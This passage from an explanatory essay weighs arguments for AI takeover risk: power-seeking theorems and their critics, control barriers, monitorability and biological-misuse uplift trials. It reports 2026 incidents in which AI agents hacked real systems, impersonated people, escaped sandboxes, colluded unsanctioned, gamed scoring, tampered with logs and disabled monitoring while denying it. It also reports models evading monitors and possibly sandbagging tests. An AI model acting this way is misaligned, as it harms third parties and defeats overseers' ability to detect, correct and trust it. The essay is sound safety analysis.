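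Both are right about people, but human behaviour is not enough to establish what AI systems would do. People who turn down easy power at others' expense often do so because they care about them. Whether an AI system would have comparable scruples depends on its training. Instrumental convergence therefore gives premise 4 little support unless premise 3 is also true. If developers can reliably instil a strong concern for people, the usefulness of power is no more alarming in an AI system than in a decent person. Without that concern, an AI system may have little reason not to seek power at people's expense.

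Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could be false. Training will penalise power-seeking that developers notice, and might produce systems that never consider such plans. He suspects this would be a "delicate dance", because a system would have to understand exactly how power could help it yet consistently ignore this. But he also says this is one of the places where the argument's abstractions are most likely to mislead.

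### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Some researchers have tried to formalise instrumental convergence mathematically. The best-known result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, concerns an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each.

Suppose an agent can either let people shut it down, which leaves it in one state permanently, or enter a room with three places where it can settle permanently. Each of these four final states has a different reward, and the agent will head for the highest. Across all the possible ways to arrange the rewards among the states, the highest falls on shutdown in a quarter of cases and somewhere in the room in the other three-quarters, so most arrangements lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

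Turner and colleagues define the power that an agent has in state s as:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in the present state, and V*(s, γ) is the total reward from the best plan that starts there. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives more weight to later rewards. E is an average over the rewards the states might have. The formula subtracts the present reward because power concerns what the agent can achieve later, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

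The theorem applies to two states when the futures open to an agent in one include a relabelled copy of all the futures open in the other. At least as many shufflings of the rewards then give the first state more power than the second as give it less. A related theorem shows that, under some further conditions, moving to the state with more options also tends to be the best choice. Shutdown offers only one future, so it usually isn't the best choice. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents which care about the distant future will tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

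Thorstad accepts the mathematics but raises three objections to that conclusion. First, avoiding shutdown is different from seeking to disempower humanity. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people could not stop an agent that already had dangerous aims, but it does not show that an agent would have such aims. Second, "power" in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and an agent devoted to helping people would want that too. Third, an agent that likes to keep its options open need not want to remove humans. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that removing them might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

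Another objection uses an imaginary place that Thorstad calls Dreamland, where the single shutdown state is replaced by a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. An agent can enter this network but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favour entering it. If that result predicts how real agents would behave, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If it doesn't, because a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to whether the agent would avoid shutdown.

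The most damaging objection is that shuffling an agent's values does not show which values it is likely to have. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives the values of a robber, but does not show that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more arrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit it. Developers also train an AI system, imperfectly, towards particular behaviour rather than assigning its values by shuffling them.

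A defender could reply that shuffling represents our ignorance of what training will produce. But premise 3 is about how ignorant we are. The theorem may show what to expect from an agent with nearly random goals, but it is not evidence that trained systems will have such goals.

### When power-seeking is the default

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replied to Gallow and to earlier work by Thorstad. He agreed that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof that artificial agents would pursue power by default, and set out to show which part of the claim is true.

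Tarsney's agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. It always picks the course with the best expected result according to its preferences. Those preferences are random, meaning that no outcome is favoured in advance and any pattern is possible except indifference between all outcomes. The agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes.

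Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose an option that gives it more power, meaning one that lets it do everything the alternative would allow, and more. If the extra power expands the agent's options in every direction, as a large sum of money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that survives can still choose to do nothing, but it also has other options that it would lose if it ceased to exist.

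However, most real choices involve trade-offs, which may make it impossible to say which option gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two kinds of power. The first lets an agent rule out one outcome, which leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to a half, which leaves the others at a sixth each. The table shows the chance of a satisfactory outcome under each kind of power for two agents with different preferences.

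| | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to a half |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that is happy with any outcome but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that is happy with only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the first kind of power, while one that is hard to please prefers the second. Tarsney proves that no ranking of situations by power could predict the choices of random agents in every such case, so predicting what an agent will do often requires knowing something about its goals.

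The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent of Tarsney's kind wants, it could not do better than that, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. An agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power would be tempted to seek it unless the drawbacks were very large or its prospects were already excellent. In a world of many rivals, where even the strongest cannot dominate and trying is dangerous, instrumental convergence may predict very little.

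The case for premise 4 depends partly on the capabilities in premise 5. A single system far ahead of its rivals would have a much stronger reason to seek control than one of many systems of similar ability. This dependence also limits what tests can establish today, since no current system has a realistic chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Tarsney defends only part of the wider argument. He takes no position on whether the goals of actual AI systems will be anything like random, and notes that an agent could be averse to seeking power. One agent's power also need not reduce another's. If friends ordering a pizza would all go along with whatever any of them suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not defer to one another. Still, Tarsney observes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek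 power is more than enough to worry about.

### What models do under pressure

Experiments can test whether current models overstep their authority when that would help them finish a task. One of the most informative cases came from an evaluation that went wrong in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left the model's internet access on, and the safeguards that normally block hacking by Anthropic's general-release models were off.

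In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that it created fake identities and used them to submit malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Anthropic judged the behaviour severe. Carlsmith's list of possible power-seeking behaviour, written five years earlier, includes hacking, breaking out of a contained environment and impersonating humans.

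This is evidence for a weak version of Goal Pursuit. The model was assigned to retrieve one piece of data, and it deceived outsiders and attacked systems outside the exercise. This behaviour also shows the limits of Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o, because a model that can explain why such conduct is wrong may still engage in it while working on a task. But the conditions favoured misconduct. The assignment was itself to break into a network, and a model that thought it was in a simulation might have been less careful about real victims. The 21% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often the model would overstep in ordinary work.

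In laboratory tests described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism when instructed to reach their goal "at all costs". Because they had this instruction, their behaviour, though dangerous, does not show that they valued their own survival or independence.

Anthropic's monitoring of a later model, Mythos 5.1, gives some idea of behaviour outside such tests. Anthropic found improper actions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. This rate cannot be compared directly with AISI's 21%, because it concerns a different model and counts single outputs, whereas one AISI run could contain many actions. Anthropic judged that the improper actions were aimed at finishing the user's task and served no independent goal, and it found no overtly malicious actions or long-running deception. However, an outside tester saw the model exploit a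 flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, to read files outside.

Mythos 5.1 also followed a deployer's standing instructions to lie more often than other recent Claude models did, if it judged the lie to be fairly harmless. This is a failure of excessive obedience, which is almost the opposite of pursuing its own agenda. A model can thus be misaligned in one way without showing any sign of the motive that a takeover would require.

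Searches for past misconduct can miss cases. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking evaluations in which it believed Claude might have reached the internet, and in July disclosed three incidents. In August it discovered that its search had overlooked some transcripts. They contained a fourth incident, which dated from January 2026 and concerned an early Claude Opus 4.6 model. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The known incidents are rare, but the count depends on the quality of the search.

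### A large fall, and models that suspect a test

Models can also improve quickly. Anthropic tested several in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted the scenarios in which they used files or login credentials from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1% (Pogorelec 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*), and Opus 5.5, another new model, did so in 3.3%. The fall does not reflect a loss of skill, because Mythos 5.2 was also better than its predecessor at finding security flaws (Kovacs 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

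Taken at face value, this is good news about premise 3. Carlsmith had raised the possibility that developers could train systems not to seek power if they tried, and here a developer appears to have removed more than 90% of one kind of overreach within a few model versions. But Mythos 5.2 also states more often than other recent Claude models that it suspects it is being tested, so some of the improvement could be limited to situations it takes to be tests.

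Anthropic checks a model's internal activity, as well as its words, for suspicion that it is being tested. In a separate set of behavioural audits, an investigator with tools for reading this activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a definite choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The forum writer cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

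A rough calculation suggests that awareness on this scale would not explain the whole fall. Suppose that the 43% also applied to the sandbox tests, and that Mythos 5.2 never acted improperly when suspicion of a test affected its choices. All the improper actions would then come from the other 57% of scenarios, where the rate would be 3.1 ÷ 0.57, or about 5.4%, still far below 39%. Opus 5.5 did almost as well in the sandbox with a lower awareness score, which supports the same conclusion. The calculation fails if the model is best at recognising a test in the scenarios where it would otherwise be most likely to act improperly. A better check would be to suppress the internal signs of suspicion and run the same scenarios again.

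Even if a model never suspected it was being tested, tests would not fully show whether it would seek power in deployment. Carlsmith points out that a system has more influence on the world in deployment than in testing, and that a sophisticated agent might recognise the difference. Researchers cannot safely give a model a real opportunity to take over to see whether it would. They have to infer this from how it responds to small temptations, such as a password left where it can find it, and a model that resists those may still seize power when it has a real opportunity.

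The overreach Anthropic found when monitoring Mythos 5.1 served tasks that users had set. An agent that takes extra access to finish a job has little reason to keep it afterwards, and Carlsmith expects agents with short-term goals to give up power more readily once they are done. Longer assignments give an agent more reason to keep power. An agent with a week to repair some software might need a few extra passwords, but one with ten years to make a company dominant would have a continuing use for money, allies and protection from anyone who might switch it off.

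## Whether people could detect and stop a dangerous system

People could catch even a highly capable, power-seeking system early, or take back whatever power it had gained. The takeover pathway therefore needs a control premise: people would fail to notice such a system, or fail to stop it, before they lost any realistic way to regain their influence.

### What a takeover would have to achieve

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will gain great power, and asks whether people would lose theirs as a result. He distinguishes "power-to", the capacity to do a wide range of things, from "power-over", the capacity to make others do what they otherwise would not. Instrumental convergence concerns power-to, because money and technology help with almost any goal. As Tarsney's pizza example showed, one party can gain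 power-to without anyone losing it, so the claim that AI systems will become powerful does not by itself imply that people will become powerless.

Bales describes three ways people could lose power. Domination means AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people can no longer build good lives for themselves, because they cannot get food and shelter or form friendships. Disenfranchisement means humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation. Disenfranchisement that lasted for ever would be permanent disempowerment, but it need not involve incapacitation. For example, Bales imagines people keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy.

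An AI system might want power over people to use their labour or to keep them from interfering. Bales points out that this motive requires a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. A system that is too weak cannot overpower people, and a very strong one may have no need for their labour and no reason to fear them. The system would also have to gain more from force than from trade. If it attacked, people would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled.

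A system could also ruin people by taking the land, energy and materials they depend on, even if it needed nothing from them. This requires what Bales calls broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods and large areas and are never fully satisfied, but it does not require a Goldilocks zone. A system asked for advice on a single share trade in the next minute would have little use for large amounts of land or energy. Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems become far more capable than people and have broadly scoped goals. However, he finds the arguments for those assumptions speculative and leans towards scepticism, though he considers the matter unsettled.

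### The barriers to a takeover

Developers and the rest of society have several ways to stop a system from gaining lasting control, and a takeover requires all of them to fail.

| Barrier | What it is for | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | Revealing dangerous abilities or tendencies before anyone relies on the system | The system behaves differently in tests, or the tests leave out the situation that matters |
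| Monitoring | Noticing harmful actions while the system works | Reviewers see too little, see it too late or face too many alerts |
| Containment | Limiting the computers, money and people that the system can reach | The isolation has a flaw, or someone grants wider access |
| Shutdown | Ending the system's activity | Copies run elsewhere, or nobody with authority acts in time |
| Wider social resistance | Letting companies, courts, armies and the public refuse to cooperate and take back control | People depend on the system or disagree about the danger |

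A system does not have to face these barriers in order, since an agent could cause harm during training, before any pre-release evaluation. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development, and that progress has outpaced several practices for overseeing the most advanced systems.

The barriers also depend on one another. An off switch doesn't help if nobody notices that it is needed. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers commonly use one advanced AI agent to monitor another. A weakness that the two agents share could affect both the behaviour of the monitored agent and the other agent's check on it.

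### Why people might not "just switch it off"

An operator can usually stop a model that runs only on the operator's own machines. OpenAI now has a central system that ends a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). But someone must first notice a problem and decide to give the order. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's automated tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and that staff must pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Alerting staff and deciding to stop can therefore take an hour, about a hundred times as long as carrying out the order, in addition to the time the tools take to detect the activity.

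A system is harder to shut down when copies of it run in several places. A trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it on other suitable computers. Shutting down one company's data centre would not stop a copy in another country. That copy might still be stopped, because it would need expensive hardware and a lot of electricity, which give its owners or the authorities a chance to find it.

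Dependence on AI systems could make an off switch too harmful to use, even if it worked. If AI systems ran a country's payments, hospital rotas and freight, switching them all off would cause a disaster. Cappelen and colleagues expect the integration of AI into the economy and private life to create "points of no return" after which people find it harder and harder to resist further development. People sometimes accept enormous disruption in an emergency, as when governments closed much of the world economy in 2020 to slow the spread of COVID-19. But they would first have to agree that there was an emergency, and a system trying to keep its position would have reason to prevent that agreement.

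### The break-in at Hugging Face

Several barriers failed at once in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. The investigators write in their opening statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

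About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated through an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a summary by the Argentine university FIE UNDEF. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

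The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported OpenAI's early account, in which the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Both accounts describe agents trying to do well on an assignment, and neither suggests that they sought lasting control over anyone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a discussion of the investigation on the forum LessWrong, includes a report that at least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A commenter there criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms on the investigators and wanted them to have the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have.

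The investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and left out a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, according to OpenAI's account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One of the agents falsely denied having done so. METR has also documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

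OpenAI has twice paused some of its model training. In August it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards successful attempts, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two main reasons: the break-in, and early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to more of its models' activity. After a research model gained limited internet access, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it now trains such models without live internet access, and a run stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

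One reading of this record is that the controls failed. A flaw in the isolation affected more than a thousand agents at once, they coordinated for days, and another containment failure followed within weeks of the August changes. The opposite reading is that people contained the damage. They discovered what the agents had done, stopped it, brought in outside investigators and tightened the rules, and nothing suggests that the agents came close to gaining lasting power.

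Both readings are accurate, but they concern different barriers. The break-in is strong evidence that containment and monitoring can fail together, and that large numbers of agents can cooperate in ways nobody authorised. It is much weaker evidence about shutdown and wider resistance. These agents were only pursuing a good score, so they were probably easier to stop than a system with long-term plans. The record also includes only the incidents that somebody noticed.

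### Whether monitoring is getting harder

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as they intend. Monitors can check a model's actions, such as the commands it runs, and read its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers or acts. That text can reveal an intention before the model carries it out, but only if the model writes down the relevant reasoning.

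Mikulik and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called monitoring models' written reasoning promising but possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their design choices would affect it. Early evidence was encouraging. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to control what they wrote in their reasoning.

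By November the company's researchers were less hopeful. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) examined how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control the reasoning they do write. Some design changes improved unwritten reasoning, as did better pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Later stages of training could increase control over the written text. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

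AISI found a similar trend in December. Its tests indicate that many of the properties on which monitoring relies are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated" (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). In these tests, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models had solved this way would take about six minutes.

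In another experiment, AISI asked models to try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but did not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model tested scored 32%, so the rate has not risen steadily. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all its runs (0.36 × 0.45) ended in an undetected escape. AISI used a version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

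These tests measure whether a model can avoid a monitor when asked to, so they do not show how often a model would do so on its own initiative. This limitation matters less for long-term safety than it might seem, because monitoring is meant to catch systems with bad intentions, however rare they are, and a monitor that works only on cooperative models provides little protection against takeover.

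Developers are also trying methods that do not rely on reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI uses automated classifiers that examine a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass possible problems to automated investigators, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. AISI does not think such methods can yet fully replace readable reasoning.

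### How a developer argues that a model is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. The aviation and nuclear power industries have used similar arguments for decades. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds for AI. An inability argument is that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had those capabilities. An alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

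Google DeepMind published an inability argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns "scheming", the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend, and runs as follows:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances.
2. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
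3. Therefore, it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. An outside team spent about four person-months checking them and reported the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). The team praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly, releasing its tests and avoiding the harder task of proving that the model was aligned, but also found serious gaps.

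Google DeepMind compared AI systems with employees to support the claim that a dangerous system would need exceptional stealth. It argued that ordinary oversight has historically prevented all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company. The reviewers answered with two accidents that required no stealth, only privileged access and a failure of ordinary checks. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

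The CrowdStrike case is the better counterexample because Knight Capital's loss was too small to count as "severe harm" under the reviewers' threshold. Google DeepMind had not defined the term, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. Both incidents were accidents, whereas the safety case concerns deliberate deception. But if a mistake can pass ordinary checks and do that much damage, a harmful change that looks like a mistake might pass them too.

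The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. A model might deliberately underperform on tests, or do better with extra tools and memory. This problem is worse with later models. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

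Comparing AI with employees has other weaknesses. AI systems work faster than people, many copies can make the same error at once, and they can produce more output than anyone could review. Human supervisors get tired of alerts and tend to trust automated systems too much. Barrett and colleagues also describe how one model could weaken a company's safeguards, or staff could let them decay by relying too heavily on AI, and a later model could then exploit the gap. Someone who made a safety case for each model separately could miss this.

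The reviewers' threshold for severe harm is far below civilisational failure. A safety case could fail to rule out a billion-dollar accident and still give good grounds for thinking that a model cannot take over the world. Inability arguments also hold only while models lack certain abilities, and companies are working to give their models more of those abilities. Once inability arguments fail, developers will need control arguments, which depend on the monitoring that AISI found to be weakening, or alignment arguments, which are harder to prove.

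Company commitments do not yet ensure that a dangerous system would be detected and stopped. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Measures against loss of control were especially undeveloped, and policies often left companies free to decide whether to pause. The scores measure written policies rather than practice, and they predate the changes of 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

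### How reliable oversight would have to be

Good oversight may still not be enough if people need it for a very long time. Cappelen and colleagues argue that nearly every safety method passes through a "bottleneck" that can fail, such as a human supervisor, a regulation or a shutdown switch. Even a small risk then accumulates. If the chance of failure is p in each year, and the years are independent, the chance of getting through n years without a failure is:

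(1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of failure is 1% each year, the chance of a century without a failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The table shows how quickly the requirement becomes stricter.

| Yearly chance of failure | Chance of 100 years without failure | Chance of 1,000 years without failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

Nobody has measured the yearly chance for AI, so 1% is only an illustration. The calculation also assumes that the rate is known and constant. If the true rate is equally likely to be zero or 2%, the risk in the first year is still 1%, but the chance of a safe century rises to about 57%, because there is a 50% chance that oversight never fails.

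A more hopeful reply is that oversight will improve, perhaps with help from AI. If the yearly risk started at 1% and halved every decade, the chance of a safe century would be about 82%, and later centuries would add almost no risk. There is some evidence of improvement. A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way round one model's safety rules and several hours for a later generation, a roughly 40-fold increase. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Those safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing a model, so the result is only weak evidence about whether people could control a model that was working against them.

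Cappelen and colleagues accept that AI can help make AI safer, but they expect new capabilities to sometimes arrive before the means to control them. Even if these dangerous periods were rare, the total risk could be high. If nine years in every decade carried no risk and the tenth carried a 10% risk, the chance of a safe century would be only about 35%.

The calculation also depends on what counts as a failure. Oversight failed repeatedly in 2026, but people were still in charge afterwards. If one failure in ten were beyond recovery, a 1% yearly chance of failure would mean a 0.1% yearly chance of permanent loss, and about a 90% chance of avoiding it for a century. Small failures can also reduce later risk if people learn from them. After the July tests in which Mythos 5 acted against real people, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations and reconsidered their design, tightened internet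 access and introduced live monitoring (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

People can learn from early AI failures only if those failures are survivable, visible and similar enough to later ones. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody restricts further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. A near miss could be enough warning, but people may conclude that the safeguards worked and carry on.

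Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that safety would last, because developers who have made one system safe tend to build a more powerful one. One of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted two weeks, and another lasted eleven days.

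## Deliberate misuse, and the step from disaster to permanent collapse

An AI system that always did what its user wanted would never take over on its own, but it could help that user kill large numbers of people or seize power. Making systems more obedient would not prevent this, because the danger comes from the user. A small group might use AI to make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A political leader or a company might use it to gain power that nobody could take back.

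The argument about misuse by small groups has three premises: AI gives attackers substantial help that they could not get elsewhere, safeguards fail, and defences lag behind attacks. If all three are true, the result is a disaster. Showing that the disaster would lead to extinction or irreversible collapse takes a further argument, which writers on the subject often skip.

### How much models help novices

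Researchers use "uplift" to mean the difference between what people can do with AI and what they could do without it. A model that can answer many virology questions may still provide little uplift if its users could have found the same facts online or cannot carry out its instructions.

The largest public laboratory trial found no clear evidence that AI models helped novices complete the core tasks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, without using a dangerous virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' misuse filters were off. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the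 internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance.

With so few successes, the trial could have missed a real benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members reached the step. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have more than doubled people's chances, or reduced them by about a quarter. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

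Novices gained much more when the work was entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours allowed for some sets. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets had scores from experts working without AI, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so people may gain more as they learn to use the models well.

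Other trials also give mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students in 2024 and found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4. An Anthropic laboratory study found no evidence of uplift but had only eight participants. A later trial found that Claude Opus 4 improved results 2.53-fold.

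One explanation for the gap between computer and laboratory is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire through repetition. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that this explains only part of the gap. They re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations for one of the tasks in Hong's trial. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the practical stage. But only 29 had used a workable plan in their final attempt, so the success rate at that stage could have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%, instead of 12 in 56, or 21%. Many of the others had followed a bad plan, and the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, which is a reason to expect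 more uplift from them. However, people who chose a good plan may also have been better at laboratory work, and only a new trial could show the size of the effect.

Some biosecurity researchers think people rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, draw on their team's roughly 60 years of laboratory experience to argue that relying on attackers' inexperience is a weak security strategy. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out difficult chemistry to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined amateur can succeed, but in chemistry rather than virology, and we don't know how many others tried and failed.

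Complete novices may also be the wrong people to study. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology could gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers. Specialists would mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting.

Even modest uplift matters if enough people try. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. If 100 groups tried and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance, the expected number would be 0.1. Raising each group's chance by 40% would increase the expected number to 0.14, and quadrupling each group's chance would increase it to 0.4. These inputs are invented, and none of the trials measured success at making a weapon. AI might also increase the number of attempts by persuading people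 that they could make a weapon.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches no firm conclusion on whether AI models would help novices make biological weapons. It notes that several developers could not rule this out for models they released in 2025, and added safeguards as a precaution. It also notes that material barriers to making such weapons may remain.

### Whether safeguards would stop an attacker

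In the study by Zhang and colleagues, which used models from the first half of 2025, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Later safeguards take much longer to bypass, but AISI's testers have still bypassed every one they tried.

Safeguards also require judging what a user intends. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, reported by Anthropic in September, in which the company blocked scientists whose research could have contributed to biological weapons. According to ABC News, one request concerned a proposal to make a mosquito-borne virus progressively more harmful. Anthropic acknowledged that such work could also lead to better vaccines. Gounder points out that no law required the company to act.

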